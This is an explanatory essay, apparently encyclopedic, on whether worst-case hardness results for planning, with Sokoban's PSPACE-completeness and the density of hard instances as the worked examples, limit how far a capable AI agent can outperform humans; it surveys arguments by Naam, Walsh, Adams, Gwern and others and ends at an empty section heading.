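# Do worst-case hardness results for planning limit what a general problem-solving agent can do?

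## The argument that hard problems limit capable agents

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. For many problems, including most general forms of planning, theorists have strong reasons to think that no fast method works on every input. A *general problem-solving agent* is a system that takes goals of many kinds and finds plans for them. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that if planning is hard for any computer, even a very capable agent will face the same limits as everyone else, and its lead over people will stay small. Others reply that the results concern inputs the agent may never meet.

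### Sokoban as a planning problem

The usual example is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player guides a warehouse keeper around a walled grid to push every box onto a storage square. The keeper can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices.

Even ordinary Sokoban levels have large search spaces and long solutions. *Sokoban* (1999), part of a talk on search methods, gives the size of the search space as about 10^98 positions, compared with 10^19 for Rubik's Cube and 10^13 for the 15-puzzle (the sliding-tile game). Solutions to the levels in a standard test set take between 97 and 674 pushes.

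Sokoban is a *planning problem*, in which the task is to find a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a start state to a goal. *Satisficing* planning means finding any such sequence, while *optimal* planning means finding one with the fewest actions or the lowest total cost. In STRIPS, an early notation for planning problems from the Stanford Research Institute, a state is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action has preconditions and effects. For example, to push a box from square 12 to square 13, the keeper must stand on square 11 and square 13 must be empty. Afterwards, the box is on square 13 and the keeper is on square 12. A delivery round or a robot's assembly job can be described in the same way.

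### Hardness and the worst case

In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general question, such as whether a given Sokoban level has a solution. An *instance* is one particular input, such as a level with a specific layout of walls and boxes. The size of an instance is the length of its description, which for Sokoban is roughly the number of squares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that theorists measure the resources needed to solve a problem as a function of that size. The theorems about Sokoban therefore concern boards of every size and don't measure the difficulty of any single level. Once somebody has solved a level, a very fast program can solve it by printing the known solution.

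An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have an efficient algorithm. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps is not efficient. At n = 100, it takes about 10^30 steps, compared with ten thousand for an algorithm that takes n² steps.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to solve but can be checked by looking at the finished puzzle. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. It contains NP, which contains P.

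Sokoban is in PSPACE but is not known to be in NP. The natural proof that a level is solvable is a solution, but that may be too long to count as a short proof. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) contrasts Sokoban with games in which every move uses something up, since the number of moves in Sokoban need not be bounded by any polynomial in the size of the board. A program can still decide whether a level is solvable using only polynomial memory. To find out whether position B is reachable from position A within 2^k moves, it tries every possible midpoint in turn and checks whether A can reach the midpoint, and the midpoint can reach B, each within half that number of moves. It checks each half in the same way and reuses its memory for every new midpoint, so it stores only about k positions at a time. Since a board with n squares has at most exponentially many positions,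 k need only be proportional to n.

A *reduction* efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so an efficient algorithm for the second problem can also be used to solve the first. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) showed that STRIPS planning is in general PSPACE-complete. Joseph Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proved the same for Sokoban by building levels that imitate a computer with limited memory. Hearn and Demaine's *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* strengthened Culberson's result to levels without walls.

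An efficient algorithm for all Sokoban levels would therefore yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Nearly all theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. They have proved only that if P ≠ PSPACE, then no efficient algorithm solves every level. The more famous conjecture P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists such separations among the field's important open problems. Claiming that the worst case takes *exponential* time requires a stronger assumption, because P ≠ PSPACE alone does not rule out algorithms that are slower than any polynomial but much faster than 2^n. To rule those out, theorists usually invoke the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst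 case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describe that hypothesis as widely believed but open.

These results all concern *worst-case hardness*. If the conjecture is true, every efficient algorithm fails on some Sokoban levels, but the theorem doesn't show how many or which ones. Theorists study the worst case because, according to the same notes, it is often a more reliable measure of a problem's difficulty than an average, which means little without fairly specific assumptions about which inputs occur.

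### The five premises

To get from these theorems to a limit on agents takes several further steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Important tasks have the form of hard problems. Scheduling, routing, design and planning are all, in their general form, hard for NP or for PSPACE.
2. No efficient algorithm solves all instances of a hard problem.
3. The instances that an agent meets are among the hard ones.
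4. The agent must solve those instances exactly as posed. It cannot settle for a slightly worse answer, alter the task or go around it.
5. Where cost grows exponentially, a stronger agent gains little. If an instance of size n takes 2^n steps, then a computer a thousand times faster can handle, in the same time, only size n + 10.

The conclusion is that any agent's capability has a ceiling, and that the ceiling is not far above human capability.

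Complexity theory establishes much of the first premise and, if the conjectures are true, the second. That agents meet hard instances and have no way around them are claims about the world. The fifth premise turns a limit on all computers into a limit on how far one agent can surpass another. The conclusion requires this step because a limit on all computers could still be far beyond what people have reached.

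Few people who hold the argument set it out like this. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructed it in eight steps in order to attack it. In that version, most of an agent's tasks are in difficult complexity classes, and such tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can. Solving these brings slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term consequences. The last three steps extend the conclusion from one AI to all of them. Gwern treats the claims about hard instances and exact solutions as hidden assumptions of the first step rather than as separate steps. Gwern also splits the fifth premise into three steps and rejects it, arguing that constant factors, extra hardware and compounding advantages can all make the gap between agents large.

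### Naam, Walsh and Adams

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post first written for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself faster and faster until it far surpasses humans, rather than against AI capability in general. Naam objects that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". The post's example is computational chemistry, which is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s. Exact modelling requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take time that grows with the square of the system's size.

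Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could add only 19%, because the square root of 1.41 is about 1.19. The gains keep shrinking, and together they could at most double the first AI's intelligence. (In an older version of the post, which Gwern quotes, the first successor had only 70% of its maker's intelligence.) In a follow-up post, Naam goes further, calling it "not at all unlikely" that the difficulty of raising intelligence grows exponentially, as it does for exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities). Naam's argument rests mainly on the first and fifth premises, and the hard problem in it is designing better minds. It allows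 for digital minds at or above human level, which Naam considers possible.

Hertling (2014) offered what he called a slight rebuttal in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, soon after the two posts came out. He compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which combines several probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, put computational complexity last among six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argues that exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with algorithms whose computational demands grow faster than exponentially, and that no improvement in computers makes an undecidable problem decidable. He partly accepts the objection that much of the theory is about the worst case and much of AI consists of *heuristic algorithms*, fast methods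 that may be wrong or give up on some instances. But he holds that there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics", and that some classes of problems will be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers. This gives the fourth premise some support, since an agent that settles for less than the exact answer may still fail. Walsh does not, however, draw the argument's full conclusion. In the same article he predicted AI of superhuman ability within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its growth would run away.

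The most sweeping and most recent version of the argument is Keith Adams's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026), written against people who want drastic measures to stop a superintelligence. Adams complains that "intelligence" has no definition from which anyone could prove a theorem, whereas hardness has one that depends on neither the machine nor the cleverness of the algorithm's designer. The debate should therefore start from problems rather than imagined solvers, Adams argues, because humanity's natural computational objectives are "boxed in on all sides by hard problems" and a superintelligence would face the same limits. Adams adds that where such limits don't arise naturally, engineers could create them, as cryptographers do when they make reading a message without the key depend on solving a hard problem. Adams acknowledges that P ≠ NP is unproved, but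 says all serious students of the question believe it, and offers no exact recipe for turning hardness into AI safety.

Adams's three examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, and packing a bag with a weight limit. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives everyday examples: ordering errands, packing suitcases, seating wedding guests and scheduling meetings for a dozen busy people. Ten errands can be ordered in more than three million ways, and fifteen in more than a trillion. The post concedes that heuristics often give good-enough results, but argues that each time the standard for "good enough" rises, the work can multiply. When questioned in the comments, its author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances. A separate argument,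 a claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is itself intractable, concerns building an agent rather than the tasks it will face.

### A reply in short form

Max H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued the opposing view in the first item of a 2023 list, *10 quick takes about AGI*. Max H accepts that if a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, nobody, not even a superintelligence, has a deterministic algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time. But this does not show that any particular instance is hard. An instance may have a regularity that an agent can exploit, or it may yield to a heuristic, an approximation or a randomised method. The agent may also be able to avoid the problem altogether. For example, someone facing a Sokoban level in a real warehouse could fetch a machine that pulls the boxes instead of pushing them.

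Max H therefore objects that people point out that ideal decision-making is computationally intractable without explaining why this limits any actual human or AI. Max H suspects that the complexity results will turn out to be mostly irrelevant once these people make their claim precise enough to test.

One unconvinced commenter proposed combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities with every added choice, as a soft limit on intelligence, arguing that even an agent with clever shortcuts must eventually search for the best answer by trying. The respondent pointed to computer chips, which someone who did not know that people had designed them might well guess would take an intractable amount of trial and error to design. The respondent accepted that some ciphers would probably hold against a superintelligence. Some technologies might also turn out to require solving an intractable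 problem, but the respondent took the human record in design as weak evidence that they do not.

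## How a reduction builds hard Sokoban levels

Theorists proved Sokoban hard by translating instances of a problem they already regarded as hard into levels designed for the purpose, not by studying the levels that people play. The details of the translation matter to the argument's third premise, that agents meet hard instances, because the proofs guarantee hard levels only among those that the translation can produce.

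### Many-one reductions

The standard translation is a *many-one reduction*, a polynomial-time program f that turns each instance x of the known hard problem into one Sokoban level, f(x). The level has a solution exactly when the answer to x is yes. The reduction is called "many-one" because f may turn many different instances into the same level.

An efficient algorithm for Sokoban would then answer x by solving f(x). If f turns an instance of size n into a level of size n², and the algorithm takes m³ steps on a level of size m, solving f(x) takes n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial.

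In this argument, the algorithm runs only on levels of the form f(x), which make up the *image* of the reduction. The argument would still hold if the algorithm failed on every other Sokoban level.

The "no" half of the proof is usually harder. If the answer to x is yes, the designer of the reduction only has to give one solution to the level, but if the answer is no, the designer must show that no sequence of pushes solves it, even one that nobody intended.

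### From a machine to a warehouse

Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick proved Sokoban NP-hard in 1995, according to Erik Demaine's overview *Pushing Blocks*. They left open whether it was also PSPACE-complete. Culberson proved this two years later in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*.

Culberson started with the Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that stands over one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which state comes next and which way the head moves. Bounding the length of the tape limits the machine's memory, and every problem in PSPACE is the question of whether some such bounded machine accepts a given input. A method for turning any such machine and its input into an equivalent level therefore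 covers all of PSPACE.

In Culberson's levels, the keeper's position represents the head's position. Each tape cell becomes a cluster of corridors and small rooms, and the boxes in the rooms record the symbol. A player might try to push boxes in ways that match no step of the machine, so Culberson designed the levels so that every such route is either blocked or leads to an *unrecoverable* position. A position is unrecoverable if no sequence of moves can bring all its boxes to storage squares. A level has exactly as many storage squares as boxes, so it becomes unsolvable if even one box can no longer reach a storage square.

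### A room that stores one bit

One of Culberson's devices is the *reverser*, which the keeper can cross in only one direction at a time. It fits in a room six squares wide and two high:

```
########
#      #
# $ $  #
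## ## ##
```

Here # is a wall and $ is a box. The squares of the lower row are numbered 1 to 6 from the left. The boxes stand on squares 2 and 4, which are also their storage squares. The gaps below squares 2 and 5 are doorways, and each leads into a tunnel with a bend. Potma (2018) analyses these devices square by square in a bachelor's thesis, *An exponential construction for Sokoban*, and points out that a box pushed into a bend can never move again. No box can therefore travel from one device to another.

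A keeper who arrives at the left doorway finds a box directly ahead on square 2. The only possible push moves the box up into the top row, against the wall. The keeper cannot get above it to push it back down, so it can only slide left and right. Because its storage square is in the lower row, the level can no longer be solved.

A keeper who arrives at the right doorway can step onto square 5 and walk around the room by the top row. To leave by the left doorway, the keeper must clear square 2, and there are two tempting ways to go wrong:

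- Pushing the box from 2 to 1 puts it in a corner, where it stays for ever.
- Pushing it from 2 to 3 puts it next to the box on 4. Neither box can then move along the wall, because the keeper would have to stand where the other box is.

The keeper must instead start with the other box. Standing on 3, the keeper pushes it from 4 to 5, then walks round to 1 and pushes the remaining box from 2 to 3. The keeper is now on square 2 and can walk out through the left doorway.

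The boxes now stand on 3 and 5, mirroring the starting position. The right doorway is now the fatal one, and the keeper can cross only from left to right. The keeper can also push a box down into a doorway, but Potma shows that this only closes off routes.

The reverser therefore stores one bit, the direction of the next crossing. The storage squares are 2 and 4, so the level is not solved until the keeper has crossed back.

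To make a memory that a machine can read and write, Culberson joined a reverser to a second small room with two more boxes. This forms the *pass-reset*, a door that lets the keeper through once each time it is opened. While it is closed, a keeper who tries to walk through must push two boxes together against a wall. To open it, the keeper enters through the reverser, moves a box aside and leaves through the reverser. The next time the keeper walks through the door, the only safe way past the boxes returns both to their storage squares, which closes the door again.

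### Running the machine

Each tape cell has one of these doors for each symbol (0, 1 and blank), and only the door for the current symbol is open. The keeper enters the cell along a corridor for the machine's current state and can continue only through the open door. Walking through it closes it, which erases the symbol, and leads to a corridor for that combination of state and symbol. There the keeper can open the door for the symbol the machine should write, and must open a door that selects the next state in order to leave the cell.

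Corridors on a flat board have to cross, so Culberson also built a crossing that lets the keeper walk straight through but not turn into the other corridor. The crossing is by far the most complex device in the proof.

When the machine accepts its input, the doors that represent the symbols left on the tape are still open, with boxes out of storage, so the level would remain unsolved even though the answer is yes. Culberson therefore added a corridor that the keeper can reach only after the machine accepts, and from which the keeper can visit every cell and close its doors. A player could also have skipped the writing step in each cell and put all the boxes into storage without the machine ever accepting. To prevent this, Culberson placed one more box out of storage in the new corridor.

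With these additions, the level has a solution exactly when the machine accepts. The translation is also fast because it doesn't run the machine. A program draws the same cluster of devices for every tape cell and sets the doors to encode the input. The size of the board is proportional to the length of the tape, even if the machine would run for exponentially many steps. But the length of the solution is proportional to n + t, where n is the number of input symbols and t is the number of steps the machine takes on that input.

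### Logic gates without walls

Hearn and Demaine proved the same theorem by a different method, designed to work for other puzzles too. They first defined an abstract game called *constraint logic*, played on a network of points joined by arrows, each with a weight of 1 or 2. A move reverses one arrow, and the arrows pointing into each point must always have a total weight of at least 2. The question is whether a chosen arrow can ever be reversed.

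Two kinds of point are enough to build everything else. An AND point joins two arrows of weight 1 and one of weight 2. The weight-2 arrow can point outwards only if both weight-1 arrows point inwards. An OR point joins three arrows of weight 2, and any of them can point outwards as long as at least one of the other two points inwards.

Hearn and Demaine used these parts to build networks that evaluate statements of the form "for every value of x there is a value of y such that...", where the variables are true or false. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The part of the network that represents "for every" lets the player continue only after the rest of the statement has been shown to be true twice, once with the variable false and once with it true. It needs memory to record the first success. Each further "for every" can therefore double the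 number of moves, so a small network can need a very long sequence of them.

To transfer the result to Sokoban, Hearn and Demaine only had to build the two kinds of point out of boxes and connect them. In their AND device, the keeper can safely push the output box left only after pushing one input box left and the other up. A keeper who pushes the output box too early can never reach its far side to push it back, which makes the level unsolvable because every push in a solution must be reversible. The connections are lines of boxes along a thick wall, in which each box can move only after its neighbour has made room. The walls are blocks of boxes packed too tightly to move, so the theorem holds even for levels without real walls. The method also avoids Culberson's complicated crossing, because Hearn and Demaine showed how to remove crossings within constraint logic.

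Hardness of this kind does not depend much on the exact rules. Demaine concludes in an overview that block-pushing puzzles are at least NP-hard under every combination of rules he considers, and theorists have proved PSPACE-completeness for planning languages and airport ground traffic. But there are exceptions among related puzzles. Hearn and Demaine note that sliding single-square blocks around a box is easy, while sliding dominoes is PSPACE-hard.

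The devices themselves are much more fragile. DeStefano and Liang (2025) settled a question that had been open for 25 years in *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets*. In Push-1, the player pushes one block at a time and only has to reach a goal square, and there are no fixed walls. One of their devices closely resembles the reverser and also has two blocks in a two-by-six room. After several versions turned out to have flaws, they wrote a program that tries every way of using a device and checks the result against its intended behaviour. They found that very similar designs could allow radically different behaviour. Changing a few squares in such a level may therefore break the computation it was built to carry out.

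### Levels with exponentially long solutions

Culberson's result on solution length implies that some levels have extremely long solutions, since a machine with a short tape can run for an exponential number of steps before it accepts. Potma constructed such levels directly, based on an earlier construction by John Hoffman, and proved how fast the length of their solutions grows.

The level is a row of N identical rooms. Each room contains a pass-reset and stores one bit, which starts at 0. The keeper enters a room at exit A. If the bit is 1, the keeper can go through exit C to the next room, and doing so resets the bit to 0. If the bit is 0, the way to C is closed, and the keeper can only set the bit to 1 and leave by exit B, which leads back to the start of the row. The last box that needs pushing is beyond the final room.

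To get through one room, the keeper must set out from the start twice, once to set the bit and once to pass. Now suppose that getting through the first n rooms takes T(n) departures from the start. To get through one more room, the keeper must

1. get through the first n rooms, which takes T(n) departures,
2. set the bit in room n + 1 and return to the start,
3. get through the first n rooms again, which takes another T(n) departures because the first trip reset all their bits to 0.

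So T(n + 1) = 2T(n), and since T(1) = 2, a row of N rooms takes 2^N departures. Potma proved that no solution takes fewer. Three rooms take 8 departures, ten take 1,024 and thirty take more than a billion, while the board grows by only one room at a time. Potma also found that Hoffman's original room had an unintended shortcut, which lowered the count but left the growth exponential.

This limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. Even if P equaled PSPACE, an agent would need at least 2^100 steps to write out or carry out a solution to the hundred-room level, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A more intelligent agent could not find a shorter solution, because none exists.

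But deciding whether a level is solvable can be easy even when the solution is long. All of Potma's levels are solvable, so a program that recognises the pattern can answer yes at once. It can even describe the solution in a few lines, using the three steps above. Theorists still need the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE to show that deciding is hard. An agent may also need only the decision, for instance to learn that a job would take trillions of years and look for another way to do it.

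The length of a shortest solution grows at most exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe a position. In *The Nondeterministic Constraint Logic Model of Computation*, an earlier version of their paper, Hearn and Demaine observe that if n bits describe a position, there are at most 2^n positions. A shortest solution never repeats a position, so it has at most 2^n moves.

The exponential growth hardly shows on small boards. Erich Friedman's *Problem of the Month (March 2000)* asked readers for the longest solution that a level with n open squares can require. With 13 squares, the longest known solution takes 40 moves. For large boards, Hoffman's construction gives at least 2^(n/74) moves, so every 74 extra squares double this minimum. Trevor Green, another contributor, found levels whose solutions grow only with the square of n, at roughly 7n²/16 moves. Hoffman's minimum exceeds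 Green's figure only on boards with more than about 1,470 open squares. At 3,600 squares it exceeds 400 trillion moves, whereas levels in the standard test set take at most a few hundred pushes.

### What the theorem implies about a given board

If P ≠ PSPACE, each efficient algorithm fails on some levels, but there is no single level on which they all fail, and the levels one algorithm fails on may be easy for another.

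Each efficient algorithm must fail on infinitely many levels. If one failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers for those levels and get an efficient algorithm for all of Sokoban. But the theorem would hold even if the failures made up a vanishingly small share of the levels at every size.

For the same reason, the theorem applies only to boards of unbounded size. There are finitely many levels on boards of up to 20 by 20 squares, so in principle a single table could hold the answers to all of them. In the theory, looking up an answer in a fixed table counts as a constant amount of work, however large the table. Nobody could build this one, so small boards are not necessarily easy in practice. The theorem describes only how the work grows with board size, and doesn't give a size at which that growth makes levels impractical to solve. The same holds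 for Rush Hour, a puzzle in which toy cars slide lengthwise out of each other's way. The commercial version has a 6 by 6 grid, but Hearn and Demaine proved their theorem for the generalised puzzle, with grids of any size.

### Levels in the image and levels people play

The levels these reductions produce look very different from those in puzzle collections. In popular levels, as Culberson describes them, boxes are scattered around the warehouse and the player must move them some distance to a few connected storage areas. In Culberson's own levels, no box is ever more than one or two pushes from the storage square where it must end up. Nearly all the boxes start in storage, and the hard part is getting the keeper past them. Culberson considered the crossing too clumsy for practical puzzle design, and wondered how hard Sokoban would be if all the storage squares had to be connected, as they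 usually are in popular levels. His proof does not cover that case, because it relies on storage squares scattered through every device.

Counting shows how little of Sokoban such an image covers. Suppose a reduction turns inputs of 100 bits into levels of 10,000 bits. Each square of a board has seven possible states: wall, empty floor, empty storage, box on floor, box on storage, keeper on floor, or keeper on storage. Recording a square's state takes just under three bits, so 10,000 bits describe a board of about 60 by 60 squares.

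There are 2^100 inputs of 100 bits, and the reduction produces one level for each, so it produces at most 2^100 levels. There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits, so these levels make up at most one in 2^9,900 of the strings, or about one in 10^2,980. Many of the strings do not describe a proper level, because a level needs exactly one keeper and as many storage squares as boxes. But more than 2^8,000 proper levels of this size remain, so the reduction still produces fewer than one in 2^7,900 of them. Whenever a reduction makes its inputs several times longer, as Culberson's does, the share of levels it can produce shrinks exponentially as the boards grow.

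This count makes the sceptical reply plausible, since an agent might never meet a level from such a tiny and peculiar set, but it doesn't show that hard levels are rare. The image contains some easy levels and leaves out many hard ones. If the machine accepts after a few steps, for example, the level has a short solution. To make hard levels outside the image, a designer can place a hard level from the image on a larger board and fill the spare space, sealed off behind a wall, with any pattern of wall and floor. With 1,800 spare squares, this gives 2^1,800 versions of the level, all about as hard as the original. Other reductions have other images, and levels that no reduction produces may be hard for different reasons. To find out how common hard levels are, theorists have to count them directly.

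## How rare the hard instances can be

The hard levels that come from one reduction can be a tiny share of all Sokoban levels, even counting every sealed-off variation. If a hard level leaves half of a 60-by-60 board spare, each spare square can be a wall, empty floor or a box already on its storage square, so the level has 3^1,800 versions, or about 2^2,850. All the versions of all the half-size levels that the reduction in the earlier example can produce still make up less than one in 2^5,000 of the proper levels on a 60-by-60 board.

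### Disguising a hard level

The spare squares also help show that every efficient algorithm must fail on many levels. Buhrman and Hitchcock (2008), in *NP-Hard Sets are Exponentially Dense Unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly*, describe the argument for logical formulas, and it carries over to Sokoban. Suppose a fast algorithm fails on only a few levels of each size. To solve a level with n squares, a program adds a sealed area of another n squares, fills it at random and runs the algorithm on the enlarged level. The random filling picks one of 3^n levels that all have the same answer. If the algorithm fails on fewer than a tenth of 3^n levels of this larger size, the program is right at least nine times in ten, whichever level it started from. Repeating the test with new random fillings and taking the majority answer makes the risk of error negligible.

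An algorithm with so few failures would therefore give a fast randomised method for all of Sokoban, and so for all of PSPACE. Theorists do not expect such a method to exist. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) report in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* that most theorists conjecture that randomness adds nothing essential to what efficient algorithms can do. If there is no such method, every efficient algorithm fails, for infinitely many n, on at least 3^n/10 levels with about 2n squares.

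### How few failures an algorithm can have

This argument does not work for every hard problem. Buhrman and Hitchcock point out that a reduction to another problem may map all the disguised versions of an instance to the same instance of that problem. Theorists have therefore looked for limits that hold for every NP-hard problem. These limits also cover Sokoban and STRIPS planning, which are PSPACE-hard, because PSPACE contains NP and so every PSPACE-hard problem is also NP-hard.

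The first of these limits concerns *sparse* sets, which have at most polynomially many members of each length. Stephen Mahaney proved in 1982 that no sparse set is NP-hard unless P = NP. The textbook chapter *The Self-Reducibility Technique* introduces the method through a simpler case. Suppose a reduction translates logical formulas into strings, and every string whose answer is "yes" consists only of 1s. A program could then test whether a formula is satisfiable as follows:

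1. Make two copies of the formula, with the first variable set to true in one and to false in the other. The formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one copy is.
2. Translate the copies. Discard any copy whose translation contains a symbol other than 1, because its answer must be "no". If several copies have the same translation, they have the same answer, so keep only one.
3. Do the same with the next variable in every remaining copy. When no variables are left, check whether any copy has come out true.

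The second step keeps the number of copies from doubling with every variable. It limits the copies to the number of strings of 1s that the reduction can produce, which is polynomial if the reduction is fast. The program would therefore be efficient, and P would equal NP. Mahaney's theorem is harder to prove because a program cannot recognise the members of an arbitrary sparse set from their form alone.

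This result extends to fast heuristic algorithms that sometimes give the wrong answer. Anyone who could recognise the instances on which such an algorithm fails could correct it by reversing its answer on them. The original problem therefore reduces to the set of failures, by a looser kind of reduction that may reverse the answer at the end. Ogihara and Watanabe extended Mahaney's theorem to such reductions in 1991, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem errs on only polynomially many instances of each length. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that the limit also applies to algorithms that never err but sometimes answer "don't know".

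Allowing somewhat more failures leads to a similar conclusion. A quasi-polynomial function, such as n^(log n), outgrows every polynomial but stays far below 2^n. If an efficient algorithm for some NP-hard problem had only quasi-polynomially many failures, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, which would be a major breakthrough. Hemaspaandra and Williams recall a doctoral candidate who was asked at the thesis defence how often a heuristic failed, and who gave an estimate of this size without realising what it would imply.

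Buhrman and Hitchcock raised the limit further, to sets of *subexponential* density, which for every ε > 0 have at most 2^(n^ε) members of length n once n is large enough. They proved that if any NP-hard set had subexponential density, unsatisfiable formulas would have short proofs that a computer could check quickly using a small fixed table for each length. The *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of ever larger classes built on top of NP, would then collapse to its third level, which theorists consider highly unlikely. The theorem also covers the looser reductions, so it applies to the sets of inputs on which heuristic algorithms fail.

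The core of the proof is a counting argument. In its simplest form, a reduction maps a formula to a member of a thin set S exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Joining n formulas of length n with "or" makes a bundle that is unsatisfiable exactly when all n formulas are. If there are U unsatisfiable formulas of length n, they form U^n bundles, all of which the reduction sends to members of S. S is so thin that the reduction can reach fewer than 2^n of its members, so it must send at least (U/2)^n bundles to the same member, z.

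Since t formulas can form only t^n bundles, the bundles sent to z must involve at least U/2 different formulas. For each of these formulas, a bundle that contains it and translates to z is a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Repeating the argument on the remaining formulas covers at least half of them each time, so a table of at most n strings like z is enough for all the formulas of length n.

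These theorems guarantee many failures at infinitely many lengths, but not at every length. They are also all conditional. *Online Learning and Resource-Bounded Dimension* explains that proving an unconditional result about the density of NP-hard sets would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, even a set with one member would be NP-complete.

### Instances without a shortcut

Counting failures one algorithm at a time doesn't answer Max H's reply that any particular instance may have a regularity that some other method exploits. Buhrman and Hitchcock addressed this possibility with a measure called *instance complexity*. The instance complexity of an input is the length of the shortest fast program that answers it correctly and, on every other input, either answers correctly or declines to answer. It is never much more than the length of the input, because a program can store the input with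 its answer.

If some NP problems lack short proofs for their "no" answers, even with the help of tables, many instances come close to this maximum. At infinitely many lengths n, at least 2^(n^0.99) satisfiable formulas of length up to n have an instance complexity above the 0.99th power of their own length. A shortcut for one of these formulas must be nearly as long as the formula itself. Buhrman and Hitchcock proved the same for other NP-hard problems, including Sokoban, but with an unspecified power in place of 0.99. If that power is small, a fairly short program could still be enough for a large level.

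Nancy Lynch had found a related result in 1975. For any problem outside P, there is an infinite set of hard inputs, called a *complexity core*. Given any polynomial time limit, any correct algorithm finishes in time on only finitely many inputs in the core. Her construction runs through all possible algorithms, so it is not a practical way to generate hard instances. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues wrote in *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) that they knew of no practical way.

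### Padding

These theorems imply that there are many hard instances, but not that they make up a large fraction of all instances. If we add 1s to the end of each instance of an NP-complete problem until an instance of k bits has k² bits, the new problem is still NP-complete, because adding the 1s efficiently translates the old problem into the new one. But a string of length n can have the answer "yes" only if every bit after the first √n is a 1. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore wrong on at most 2^√n of the 2^n strings of that length.

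With n = 10,000, the algorithm errs on at most 2^100 of the 2^10,000 strings, or one in 2^9,900. Padding instances to the cube of their original length instead lowers the limit to about three million strings. In general, padding to the kth power of the original length gives an NP-complete problem on which the same algorithm errs on at most 2^(n^(1/k)) inputs of length n.

Buhrman and Hitchcock's theorem is therefore about as strong as it can be. They ruled out a single NP-hard problem whose number of failures stays below 2^(n^ε) for every ε at once, but padding gives a different problem for each ε. For any fixed ε below 1, 2^(n^ε) grows faster than every polynomial but is still a vanishing fraction of 2^n.

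An instance of k bits that took 2^k steps to solve still takes about that many after padding, but measured against the new length, n = k², that is only 2^√n steps. The same happens when a designer puts a small hard level on a huge board. More spare squares allow more versions of the level, but each version is easier for its size.

The ordering of these functions for large n also may not hold at moderate sizes. At n = 10,000, n^(log n) with logarithms to base 2 is about 2^177, while 2^√n is only 2^100. 2^√n overtakes n^(log n) only beyond n = 65,536.

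### Hardness shared between famous problems

Nobody would meet a padded problem by accident, so it matters whether hard instances can be this rare in well-known problems too. In 1977, Berman and Hartmanis showed that essentially all the NP-complete problems then known are the same problem in different notation, because each translates into any other by an efficient reduction that is one-to-one and reversible. They conjectured that this holds for every NP-complete problem. Satisfiability is far from sparse, so a sparse NP-complete problem would have refuted the conjecture. That possibility led Mahaney, Hartmanis's student, to his theorem.

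A one-to-one reduction sends different instances to different instances, so it cannot merge many hard ones into a few. As a result, if even one NP problem, however artificial, is hard on many of its instances, every famous NP-complete problem is hard on nearly as many. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe this consequence, which Hemaspaandra and two other colleagues noticed in 2012. Culberson's reduction is also one-to-one for any fixed machine, because the doors on the board record the machine's input, so Sokoban inherits hard instances in the same way.

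A reduction preserves the number of hard instances but can shrink their share of all instances. Suppose a problem is hard on nearly all of its 2^n inputs of length n, and a reduction turns them into formulas of length N = n². The reduction then produces about 2^√N hard formulas among the 2^N strings of length N. So some NP problems could be hard almost everywhere even if some fast algorithm for satisfiability fails on only a vanishing share of formulas. But if that algorithm fails on only quasi-polynomially many formulas, then every NP problem has an equally good algorithm.

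### Problems that are easy almost everywhere

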